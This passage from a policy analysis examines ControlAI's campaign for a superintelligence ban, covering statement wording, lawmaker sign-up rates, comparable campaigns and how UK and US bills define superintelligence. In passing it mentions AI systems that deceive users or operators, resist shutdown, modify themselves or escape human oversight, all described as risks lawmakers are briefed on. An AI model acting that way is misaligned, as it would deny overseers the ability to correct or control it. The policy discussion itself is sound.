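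These experiments are stronger evidence against the critics' position than against ControlAI's. They show that reading extinction headlines once leaves an ordinary reader about as worried about bias as before. They don't settle the effect on government attention, because a parliament has limited time for debate and a limited staff budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can hide documented harms. It treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

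Participants also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms. ControlAI's argument for narrowness depends on people seeing extinction as categorically worse than anything else AI might do. A ten-point scale may leave too little room at the top for the difference to show. If that isn't the explanation, the ratings cast some doubt on Alfour's belief that persuasion happens on its own, at least with the public.

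### A ban or something smaller

ControlAI is less strict about policy than about risk. Its plan for legislators includes licences, it calls for binding regulation in its UK statement, and its staff helped submit a UK amendment that would provide kill switches for AI emergencies. But it refuses to treat such measures as the goal. The disagreement is therefore about whether smaller measures bring a ban closer or let governments feel that they have done enough.

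Reformers in other fields have had the same argument. Sterri and Skjelbred mention socialists who wonder whether social democratic reforms will pacify workers, and animal rights activists who fear that better welfare rules will make a practice they want to abolish seem more acceptable. Reforms can improve lives soon and still leave a movement less motivated. This risk is especially serious for a ban, because its supporters have to win it and then keep governments willing to enforce it for years.

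Advocates of smaller steps often want better-funded evaluations, which test what an AI can do and whether it deceives the people running it. These tests provide some of the campaign's best material. Ben Lake, a Welsh MP who signed ControlAI's statement, devoted much of a speech on superintelligence to Apollo Research's experiments. The LessWrong critic who pointed this out thought it was an open question whether calling for an immediate moratorium would achieve more than extra support for the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. A treaty would also need inspectors who understand these systems, and evaluators are the obvious people to train them.

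Alfour's reply is mostly about honesty. He thinks that many people in evaluation groups and think tanks privately fear extinction, and keep finding respectable projects that let them avoid telling politicians so. He calls this tendency "The Spectre" and says it has diverted money and talent for a decade. This is a serious charge against evaluators who keep quiet, but it doesn't apply to those who publish test results and also tell MPs plainly what the results make them fear.

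Governments could also work on resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb harm and recover. The choice between resilience and a ban depends almost entirely on the estimated risk of extinction. Resilience is valuable if AI mostly brings cyberattacks, fraud and disruption, but it does nothing against an event that kills everyone. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten thousand should spend the next pound on resilience, while someone who shares MIRI's estimate should spend it on the ban. For estimates in between, the two policies need not compete, since a government could harden its hospitals' computers while it negotiates a treaty.

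### The rival route in Congress

By December 2026 the US Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI that stopped short of a ban. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

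| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Adam Schiff, Democrat |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations |
| Main control on developers | Power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | Binding standards, power to block models, limits on the pace of development, liability for harm to third parties | A licence before each release |

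Earlier proposals were weaker. In June, a bipartisan draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have suspended state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte's original FRONTIER Act followed in July. It included audits, incident reports and uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

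For someone who wants a ban, the most important difference is when the government can step in. The MONITOR Act requires a company to get approval before it releases a model, but a superintelligence could escape control inside the company that built it, long before anyone applied for a licence. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to addressing this because government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally.

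It would also let the regulator control the pace of development. Officials could limit how fast capabilities grow, or the inputs to developing new models, and require companies to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the regulator could in effect forbid fully automated AI research, which ControlAI also wants to prohibit as a precursor to superintelligence. Low enough limits would be hard to distinguish from a national ban.

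But the officials would be free to set the limits high. Unlike a ban, the bill would leave that decision to whoever runs the Commerce Department, who may believe that America must win a race. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The bill would also apply only to the US, so it could not replace a treaty.

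This history offers ControlAI both support and a warning. The stronger bills arrived within three months of the September warnings about extinction, and Hashim writes that vague calls to do something about AI have turned into legislative text that addresses the risks. Midterm elections fell in the same months, so the warnings may not be the only cause. But Schiff had heard about the existential threat for years and still wrote a licensing bill, so lawmakers who understand that AI might kill everyone may still compromise.

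People who prefer smaller steps usually say that they are easier to win. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, and none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), is the bill Hashim considers the strongest of the three. It is also the only one with a Republican formally behind it, though it has only one.

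## Wording the statement and asking lawmakers to sign

ControlAI wants a ban, but it first asked UK lawmakers to sign a call for regulation that doesn't mention one. It asks lawmakers to endorse a prohibition only in Canada and Germany, where it started later. The exact wording matters because campaigners can hold signers only to what they signed.

### What a UK signer has said

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for the UK has 77 words in three paragraphs. The experts' 2023 statement had 22 words, according to The Logic's *Doom Inc*.

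In the first paragraph, signers report that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Such people did sign the 2023 statement, so a lawmaker who thinks they are all mistaken could endorse the sentence without lying.

In the second paragraph, signers say in their own voice that specialised AIs, such as those that advance science and medicine, are good for growth and public services, and that "superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security". "Would" is stronger than the "could" a cautious politician would have asked for. But signers don't say what superintelligence is or whether anyone is close to building it, and a threat to national security isn't necessarily a threat of extinction. A reader of García Martínez's *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers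 on the threat* (2026) also complained that the two kinds of AI are easy to confuse, because an AI that beats every human at one specialised task might seem superintelligent too.

In the third paragraph, signers say that the UK can secure the benefits of AI and mitigate the risks if it keeps its promise to "introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made that promise in its 2024 election manifesto. A Labour MP who signs is therefore asking the government to do what it said it would, and an opposition MP can point out that it hasn't. Neither is asking for a ban. Taken literally, the sentence is also more hopeful than ControlAI's own position. ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, warns that superintelligence built anywhere could cause human extinction and that nobody has a method to control it. If so, regulation in one country would not mitigate the risk.

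A UK signer has therefore said only that eminent people are worried that AI could kill everyone, not that it could. Strictly, this falls short of the public acknowledgment that ControlAI's theory of change requires. It is fair to infer that signers take the warning seriously, since politicians rarely sign a text that opens with a warning about extinction otherwise, and most readers will probably assume they do. But a signer under pressure can easily deny it.

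People already describe the same list of signers differently. lgonza's comparison of UK campaigns calls the text a statement "recognising AI extinction risk". Fortune (2026) described a campaign for the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a security threat. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a signer introduced the statement by quoting its sentence on regulation. A sympathetic essay, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, credits ControlAI with persuading parliamentarians to back "AI safety measures". Of the four, lgonza's description goes furthest beyond what signers themselves assert.

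Miotti adds to the confusion by discussing his own demand alongside the campaign. In California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, he said countries should prohibit the development of superintelligence, and a hurried reader could assume the signers hold the same view.

### The Canadian and German texts

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada, public since June 2026, commits signers to much more.

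| Subject | UK signers | Canadian signers |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Report that experts call reducing the risk a global priority | Report that experts have warned of the risk |
| What superintelligence is | Give no definition | Define it by the dangerous things it can do |
| Security | Say that superintelligence would compromise it | Say that protection from superintelligence must be a national security priority |
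| Current development | Don't mention it | Say that several competing efforts to build superintelligence are under way |
| Action at home | Want binding regulation of the most powerful AI | Want protection from superintelligence "at home and abroad" |
| Action abroad | Ask for nothing | Want Canada to negotiate an international regime, with verification, that prohibits superintelligence |

The Canadian definition of superintelligence matters most. It covers systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". UK signers make a prediction about superintelligence that could turn out wrong, whereas the Canadian definition includes the danger, so the only question left is whether a particular AI fits it. This makes the ban easier to support, because hardly anyone wants to permit such systems. It also makes it easier to support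 for the wrong reasons, since someone who thinks such systems are impossible loses nothing by banning them. Andrea Miotti noted in March 2026 that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and signer, had used the same definition in an amendment to a UK cybersecurity bill.

The Canadian text also reports the experts' warning less accurately. It says they warned that AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The 2023 signatories said that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, not that the dangers were equally large.

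Even in Canada, signers do not themselves assert the extinction risk, although ControlAI had already asked the government to do so. In testimony to a parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca), its witness recommended that the government publicly recognise superintelligence as a security threat "that poses an extinction risk to humanity" and begin negotiating a prohibition. The signers' text keeps the call to negotiate a prohibition nearly intact but drops the direct statement about extinction risk.

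The English version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany is the Canadian text with "Canadians" changed to "Germans". In it, ControlAI still calls on Canada to negotiate the treaty, and further down the page it invites members of the House of Lords to sign. The page named one supporter, Matthias David Mieves. The editing mistakes are trivial, but a lawmaker has to defend every word to journalists and would find these awkward to explain.

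### A strong text or a long list

In the UK, ControlAI compromised on the policy, but García Martínez kept the word "extinction" in the draft even though staffers and MPs warned that nobody would sign it. She weighs such feedback by how many people gave it and how much she cares about the point, and she wants far more evidence before changing course on a core principle.

The staffers were wrong about the word "extinction", but they may have been less wrong about how cautious politicians are. The signers accepted the word in a sentence about what other people had said. Nobody has tested whether as many would sign "I believe AI could cause human extinction".

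García Martínez compares policy work to construction, where a builder should protect the structure and not lose the permit over a windowsill. In her account of the UK campaign, the statement was meant to raise awareness and build a coalition, and once parliamentarians understood the problem better, she and her colleagues could talk to them about prohibition. Asking for regulation first got more lawmakers to sign, and ControlAI could ask them for more later.

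In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter supporting Sobel's bill for a ban. The full list of 125 people who signed the statement includes members of the devolved legislatures, so the relevant group is the 93 signers from Westminster. If everyone who signed the letter had also signed the statement, about three-quarters of those 93 would have moved from supporting regulation to supporting a ban. The true share is a little lower. Stan named five signatories of the letter besides Sobel. Four of them had also signed the statement (John McDonnell, Zac Goldsmith, Arlene Foster and Robin Butler), but Floella Benjamin was not on ControlAI's list in May.

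This suggests that calling for a ban loses a campaign fewer signatures than one might fear, at least among lawmakers who have already signed something milder. It doesn't show what would have happened if ControlAI had asked for a ban in the first email.

Starting with a mild statement has two drawbacks. A lawmaker may feel that signing once was enough. A lawmaker who signed for regulation may also end up pictured on a home page that calls for prohibiting superintelligence, which is where ControlAI displays its UK supporters. Campaigners could avoid the second problem by putting both the mild statement and a call for a ban on one form and letting each lawmaker choose. They would then know how many fewer lawmakers will sign the call for a ban, though they would have to publish the shorter list next to the longer one.

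### From a cold email to a signature

lgonza's funnel has five stages, or six if getting the meeting counts separately from holding the briefing:

1. **Cold email.** ControlAI began with no parliamentary contacts and wrote to all UK lawmakers. The UK has about 1,700 MPs, peers and members of devolved legislatures, so 160 meetings means that roughly one in ten has met the staff. Constituents write as well. ControlAI's UK subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with five to ten signers, or at least 1,000 emails for each.
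2. **Meeting.** Staff meet lawmakers online or in person. García Martínez recalls an MP offering to fetch coffee when the queue was long and the meeting was already late. She declined, and her colleague asked for a black americano. He told her afterwards that someone who rushes through the talking points looks like a salesman, and she now accepts the coffee.
3. **Briefing.** Parliamentarians are often surprised that when an AI deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to. One of them stopped García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask what he could do about it, since he could "go home very aware and still not know what to do". She now brings up possible actions much earlier.
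4. **Request to sign.** The statement gives the lawmaker something to do at once. García Martínez wants a public stance because others can verify it, and it shows that the lawmaker cares and wants people to know. Signing takes very little effort. A short email is enough, and ControlAI adds the lawmaker's name and often a photograph to its website.
5. **Public statement.** Some signers go on to give a speech or write an article about extinction risk. lgonza counted 20 of these.
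6. **Parliamentary action.** A few take part in a debate or propose a change in the law. Eleven MPs co-sponsored Sobel's amendment.

The order is less rigid than it looks, because lawmakers can sign without ever having a briefing, and many did.

### What the UK conversion rate measures

lgonza gives the conversion rate for ControlAI's UK meetings as 48.5 percent. That figure covers only lawmakers who were not already supporters when the meeting began, and it leaves out everyone who signed by email or beforehand. The ratio of all signers to meetings, which includes those people, is higher. By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had 125 signers and had held just over 160 UK meetings, a ratio of 78 percent. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) reports 112 supporters and more than 150 briefed lawmakers, which gives a similar ratio.

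The two figures together show roughly how many signatures ControlAI got some other way. Suppose that all 160 meetings were first meetings with lawmakers who had not yet signed. Then briefings produced

0.485 × 160 ≈ 78 signatures

and the other 47 signers, more than a third of the list, did not need one. (That 78 people and 78 percent are the same number is a coincidence.) If some of the meetings were second visits, briefings produced fewer signatures and the 47 becomes larger.

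Emails from constituents account for only five to ten of those 47 or so. The rest may have signed because they saw colleagues' names on the list, which ControlAI hopes will happen more and more. They may also have already held the view, or thought the text mild enough to sign right away.

The 48.5 percent figure is the better measure of how persuasive a briefing is, though it probably still overstates the effect a briefing would have on the nine in ten lawmakers who never took a meeting. The 78 percent figure measures output per meeting and is useful mainly for guessing how many staff a campaign needs.

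### What Canada adds

Samuel Buteau, a former AI safety scientist at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, gives nearly all of ControlAI's briefings in Canada. Writing as Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, he reported in late November that he had briefed over 135 lawmakers, including more than 20 senators and more than 100 MPs, for at least half an hour each since July 2025. He had given over 200 briefings in all. Over 40 Canadian parliamentarians supported the statement.

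This gives a rate of about 30 percent for a text that calls for a ban. With samples of this size, the gap between 30 and 48.5 percent is too large to be due to chance. But the two figures are hard to compare, so the gap doesn't by itself show that the stronger text lost ControlAI two signatures in every five.

Most of the difficulty comes from the Bloc Québécois, a party that runs candidates only in Quebec. In June the Canadian list had 12 individual names and one entry by an MP, Martin Champoux, "on behalf of the MPs of Bloc Québécois". The campaign counted 33 supporters, so it must have counted that entry as about 21 people. If the November total counts the Bloc in the same way, only about 20 Canadians signed individually. That is 15 percent of the lawmakers Buteau briefed, or about 18 percent if he briefed every Bloc MP and they are excluded. A whole party's endorsement may be more useful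 in a negotiation than 21 individual signatures, but it is much weaker evidence of what each MP thinks.

Several other differences pull in both directions:

- The 48.5 percent leaves out UK lawmakers who signed without a briefing, and the Canadian figure may include some. The equivalent UK figure is then 78 percent, and the gap is even wider.
- Buteau had no public text to offer for most of his first year. ControlAI reports more than 120 Canadian briefings in just over nine months, nearly all of them before the statement came out in June 2026. He then had to return to people he had already briefed, and some may sign later.
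- He has briefed nearly a third of Canada's 428 MPs and senators, against roughly one in ten UK lawmakers. If the most receptive people accept meetings first, the rate should fall as a campaign reaches further into a parliament.
- Other campaigners got there earlier. *The remarkable story of AIGS Canada*, about another group that works on AI safety, mentions growing numbers of parliamentarians and officials who had heard about superintelligence and were sincerely concerned. This could have raised Buteau's rate, or lowered it if the easily persuaded had already settled on some other policy.
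- Buteau worked with Yoshua Bengio, who is probably Canada's best-known AI scientist, and this must help in Ottawa. García Martínez trained as an economist.

The stronger wording probably reduced the number of signatures, but these figures can't show by how much. They do show that one person can do well with a demanding text. The 40 or so supporters make up about 9 percent of the Canadian Parliament, while the 93 Westminster signers of the weaker text make up between 6 and 7 percent of the Commons and Lords.

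### How the UK campaign compares with eight others

In May 2026, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's campaign with eight earlier UK campaigns to judge whether 125 signatures is a lot. They picked campaigns that differed in method, size and politics, and rated how much commitment each asked for.

| Campaign | What supporters did | Number and time | Staff working on parliament | Rated commitment |
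|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (2024) | Signed the statement | 125 in 16 months | About 3 | High |
| Zero Hour (2020) | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 in 5.5 years | 1–2 | High |
| People's Pledge (2011) | Called for a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs in 12 months | 3–5 | Moderate |
| Conservative Environment Network (2010) | Joined a group of MPs | Over 130 at its peak, in 15 years | 3–5 | Low |
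| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (2022) | Signed open letters | About 50 in 3 years | 0.5–2, informal | Medium |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign (2025) | Signed an online pledge | 1,152 local councillors in 2 months | 1–3 | High |
| Greenpeace (2023) | Promised to vote on climate | 223,737 voters in 12 months | Unknown | Very low |
| Results UK (1986) | Joined all-party parliamentary groups | Over 375 in 40 years | 6–8 | Low |
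| Friends of the Earth (2005) | Signed a Commons motion | 412 in 3.5 years | 10–20 | Moderate to high |

They found that ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, or 31 per full-time person working on Parliament, which put it at or near the top on both measures. Unlike all the others, it had no insiders among its founders, no existing relationships, no celebrity supporters at the start and no established organisation behind it. Its subject was also new to Parliament. Technology companies had at least 530 documented meetings with ministers about AI, though lgonza concedes that this is a poor comparison because ControlAI mostly meets backbenchers.

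Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and belong to. ControlAI supplied part of the data and commented on the draft, and the post ends by recommending more funding for it. The authors declare the conflict of interest and invite criticism. Their arithmetic is sound, but several of their choices favour ControlAI.

The most important choice was to include 32 signers from the devolved legislatures (16 Scottish, nine Welsh and seven Northern Irish). Westminster decides defence and foreign policy, so these members can't vote on a treaty or a UK ban. Scotland and Wales elected new parliaments two days after the count, so some of their 25 signers may have left office. Not counting the devolved signers, ControlAI recruited 70 parliamentarians a year, or about 23 per staff member.

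The Westminster figure also depends on the start date. lgonza counts from December 2024, ControlAI's page on its UK work dates the systematic briefings from November, and García Martínez says she and her colleagues began briefing and asking for support that September. Counting from September lowers the figure to about 56 a year.

Peers make up roughly half of ControlAI's Westminster signers. The People's Pledge counted only MPs and signed up 87 in a year. ControlAI signed up about 35 MPs a year, as did Zero Hour, which won 192 in five and a half years. Zero Hour gained 45 parliamentarians a year with one or two staff, or 22 to 45 per staff member. ControlAI's published figure of 31 is near the middle of that range, so it doesn't support lgonza's claim that ControlAI gets more endorsements per staff member than Zero Hour.

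The commitments are unequal, and lgonza's ratings do not fully correct for this. A voter's promise on the doorstep or a councillor's online form is different from an MP's endorsement of a law. Zero Hour and ControlAI both get a "high", but Zero Hour's supporters back a particular bill, while ControlAI's signers ask the government to keep a promise it has already made, which looks like less of a commitment. The People's Pledge gets only a "moderate" for a referendum on which 81 Conservative MPs defied their party leadership in October 2011. lgonza also lists what ControlAI lacked without mentioning the advantage it had in the government's existing promise.

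Some of the choices in this comparison put ControlAI at a disadvantage. The eight other campaigns were all well known and fairly successful, so ControlAI would have looked better against an average campaign. Climate change and Europe had also been familiar subjects in Parliament for years, unlike superintelligence. ControlAI's three people recruited MPs as fast as Zero Hour did, even though they knew nobody in Westminster and most of those MPs first needed the subject explained to them.

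## What a signer needs to understand about the technology

Many lawmakers sign a campaign statement after one meeting of about half an hour, and most knew little about AI before it. Critics can reasonably doubt what such a signature is worth. A lawmaker who couldn't judge the claim before the briefing probably still can't afterwards, and may simply have met ControlAI first. The next visitor may argue the opposite just as fluently. If a bill comes to a vote, the same lawmaker won't be able to tell a ban that would stop superintelligence from one that would outlaw useful software or fail to address the danger at all.

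How much a lawmaker needs to understand about the technology depends on what they are doing. To report that eminent scientists fear extinction, they only have to check which scientists have said so. To defend that view on the radio, they need to know the argument for it and the usual objections. Before a legislature passes a ban, someone there has to work out how the ban's wording would apply to particular AI systems.

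### Relying on experts who disagree

Legislators vote on medicines and reactor safety without being pharmacologists or engineers. They rely on people who know the subject, and signing ControlAI's UK statement mostly requires them to do the same with AI. When experts broadly agree, this is a good reply to critics who say signers don't understand the technology, but AI researchers don't agree about extinction risk.

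*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a late 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5 percent. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome that bad. Yet 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

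The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran a poll for a 2025 report that asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that roughly equals human reasoning. About 70 percent of the 475 respondents opposed a halt on AGI research lasting until people can fully control the technology. About three-quarters thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI, but that answer may already be out of date. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new model, Astra, could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

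A lawmaker who defers to these researchers should take extinction seriously, because even many of the optimists gave it a real chance. But that lawmaker would probably not vote for a ban. ControlAI gets its signatures through this deference, but it needs a different argument for a ban.

Campaigners can reply that someone who builds AI isn't necessarily an expert on how people might lose control of it. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts by Severin Field, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. This helps the campaigners only a little, because the worry may have come first and led people to read about the subject.

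Experts can also support the same policy for different reasons. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes two AI company employees who back the US bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, who was not speaking for the company, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome. A lawmaker can support the ban without deciding which of them has the odds right.

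### When the next visitor calls

After Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for families.

A signer can believe all of this and still fear extinction, but needs to be able to explain how. The UK statement argues that specialised AIs can bring the benefits without the danger, but Castro was talking about more capable AI in general. If some cures need a system that reasons better than people across many fields, specialised AI won't deliver them, and the signer has to argue that those cures aren't worth the risk. Someone who has learned only that AI is "grown, not built" won't be able to make that argument.

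Research on how long persuasion lasts gives mixed results, and most of it concerns voters. Alan Gerber and colleagues randomised the timing and volume of television advertising in a 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, and found that the advertisements had strong effects that soon faded. But David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that doorstep conversations of about ten minutes in Miami reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The conversations also increased support for an anti-discrimination law, even after voters had seen arguments against it.

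A briefing is more like the doorstep conversation, particularly if the lawmaker does some of the talking. Most of ControlAI's Westminster signers appear to have later backed a bill for a ban, which is some direct evidence that signers don't change their minds quickly. It shows that they still supported the campaign, but not that they could have answered Castro. ControlAI could easily test that by calling back a sample of signers after six months and asking them to respond to his statement.

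There is also reason to think that many opponents will lobby other MPs instead of signers. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists mostly don't try to change legislators' minds. Instead, they give information, political intelligence and labour to legislators who already share their aims but have too little time and too few staff to pursue everything they care about. If this is right, an AI company's lobbyist will spend more time with MPs who are already enthusiastic about AI than with ControlAI's signers.

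ControlAI's cold emails to every UK lawmaker don't fit this model, but its later work does. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, ControlAI drafted the bill for a ban that Alex Sobel took to the Commons. Such help lets a legislator without expertise propose a long and technical law. But the expertise comes from a group that wants a particular result, so somebody else in Parliament has to be able to check it.

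### How the two bills define superintelligence

The definition of superintelligence is the hardest thing to check. ControlAI's full draft bill for the UK, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines it as any AI that can seriously damage the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't mention intelligence. Sobel described superintelligence differently to the Commons, as an entity that can improve itself, copy itself and resist shutdown. An AI with those abilities would probably meet the bill's definition, but the definition doesn't include any of them.

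Nobody can safely test whether an AI could defeat the army, so the draft also restricts what comes before:

- **Resources.** Suppliers designated by the government must keep a register of who gets computing power and how much.
- **Skills.** There are four: breaking into computers, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology. An AI has such a skill only if it can use it without meaningful human direction. Anyone who intentionally sets out to produce a "material improvement" in one commits an offence, with a maximum sentence of life in prison.
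- **Accelerants.** The draft prohibits work on getting AI to do AI research with "material autonomy", and the same maximum sentence applies.

Sanders and Casar define superintelligence mainly by comparison with people, and they changed the comparison within three weeks. Their 3 September summary covered AI that can "match or exceed" people. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill they introduced on 23 September says the AI must beat humans in most domains or tasks. Dropping "match" matters a great deal because AI that only matches people is AGI.

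Both versions include the separate test of disempowering humanity. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office promised to stop companies from building machines that humans cannot control. But the comparison with human performance has nothing to do with control, so the ban would also cover a perfectly obedient AI if it were capable enough.

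The US bill also lists six "precursor" traits. Reason, which quotes the text, reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them. The traits include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds deceiving humans, modifying its own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Stan described self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, but Roll Call described it as grounds for a ban. A lawmaker relying on the news would have had to read the bill to know which was right.

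A separate part of the bill pauses work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new federal department has written rules. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 317 years to reach that total, and 10,000 such chips would take about 12 days. This threshold is the easiest to apply because it only requires counting operations. But it is a weak measure of danger because developers keep finding ways to build more capable systems with the same amount of computing.

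### Applying the definitions to Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. Suppose Astra has the abilities the bill's sponsors attribute to today's models, and that Brockman was right to say it might be AGI.

| Definition | What an AI must do to qualify | Does Astra qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's summary | Match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks | Yes |
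| Their bill as introduced | Beat people in most tasks | It depends on which people |
| The bill's precursor list | Show any one of six traits | Yes |
| ControlAI's UK draft | Seriously damage UK security by defeating the authorities | Probably not |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Be smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks | No |

Under the summary's wording, Astra would have been a superintelligence on the day of its release, and the new agency's duties would have included supervising its destruction. The later wording is harder to apply because "human" could mean an average adult or the best specialist. If a court tested Astra on ten tasks, and it beat the average adult on eight and the best specialist on three, it would be a superintelligence under the first meaning but not the second. Neither Stan's description nor Cappelletti's makes clear which the sponsors meant.

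Astra seems to fall outside the UK draft's definition of superintelligence, since no one supposes it could defeat the British state by itself. But the draft counts the four precursor skills only if an AI can use them independently, and its definition of superintelligence has no such condition. A prosecutor could argue that an AI that helps a foreign spy get round the intelligence services can "circumvent" them and do serious damage. ControlAI almost certainly doesn't mean this, and could fix it by adding the word "independently" to the definition.

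The skills clause would be a greater legal risk to Astra's owners, although owning or using the model would remain legal. If OpenAI did a substantial part of the work in the UK, training a new version to be meaningfully better at hacking would be a crime, even with good intentions. A security firm that trained an AI to find weaknesses in hospital computers could therefore be breaking the law, because an AI that can find the weaknesses can also exploit them.

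### The objection that the ban covers AI already in use

Reason bases its objection to the Sanders-Casar bill on the sponsors' announcement, which said that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the sponsors' list of banned traits. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the ban also applies to AI that automates research.

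The objection is correct about the list of traits, and it doesn't depend on the definition of superintelligence. Supporters of the bill can fairly reply that a ban has to take effect before anyone builds a dangerous system. They may also be happy to stop today's leading models, since the bill pauses advanced AI anyway. But the pause would end, and as Reason describes the list, a model with a banned trait would stay illegal even after the new department had written its rules. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. A lawmaker who supported the bill because of those remarks might be surprised at how many systems it covers.

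Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which uses the term once without defining it. The list's first trait is similar, but would also cover an assistant that only helps human researchers work much faster.

ControlAI's draft avoids this problem by basing its test on who directs the research. An AI has material autonomy only if it helps decide the aims or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each important stage. A researcher who uses Astra to write code and approves each plan beforehand therefore complies. Unfortunately, so does a company that pays someone to approve every plan without reviewing it. For the precursor skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but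 it has no such rule for automated research, which may be the most important thing it prohibits.

Finding that loophole takes no mathematics, but the reader has to compare two sections of the draft and know roughly how an AI laboratory works. A lawyer with no knowledge of AI could find other mistakes. For example, section 20 sets the fine for an offence under section 13(7), but 13(7) is a duty to review an assessment, and the offence is in 13(9).

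The draft bill leaves much of the technical detail to the Home Secretary, who would prescribe the precautions developers must take and could set thresholds for what counts as a "material" improvement. MPs could vote on the bill without settling these questions, but they would be leaving them to a minister who might know no more than they do. Most of the regulations would take effect unless Parliament objected.

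A US bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would instead help Congress learn more first. According to its text on Congress.wiki, it would set up a testing programme to help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or escape human control. Most signers could let a committee study the results and then follow the colleagues they trust, as legislators do on many technical bills. A parliament considering a ban would then need a handful of members and advisers who can work out how each clause applies to a model like Astra, and they should not all come from ControlAI.

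## Publishing the names so that support becomes common knowledge

Lawmakers who follow trusted colleagues when voting on AI need to know what those colleagues think. ControlAI publishes its signatories' names on its website and announces the total as it grows. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez calls this a "deliberate bet" that the problem has to become common knowledge before anyone can solve it. She and her colleagues expected progress to be slow until enough people knew about the risk, after which support would spread through lawmakers' own networks.

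### What private agreement can't do

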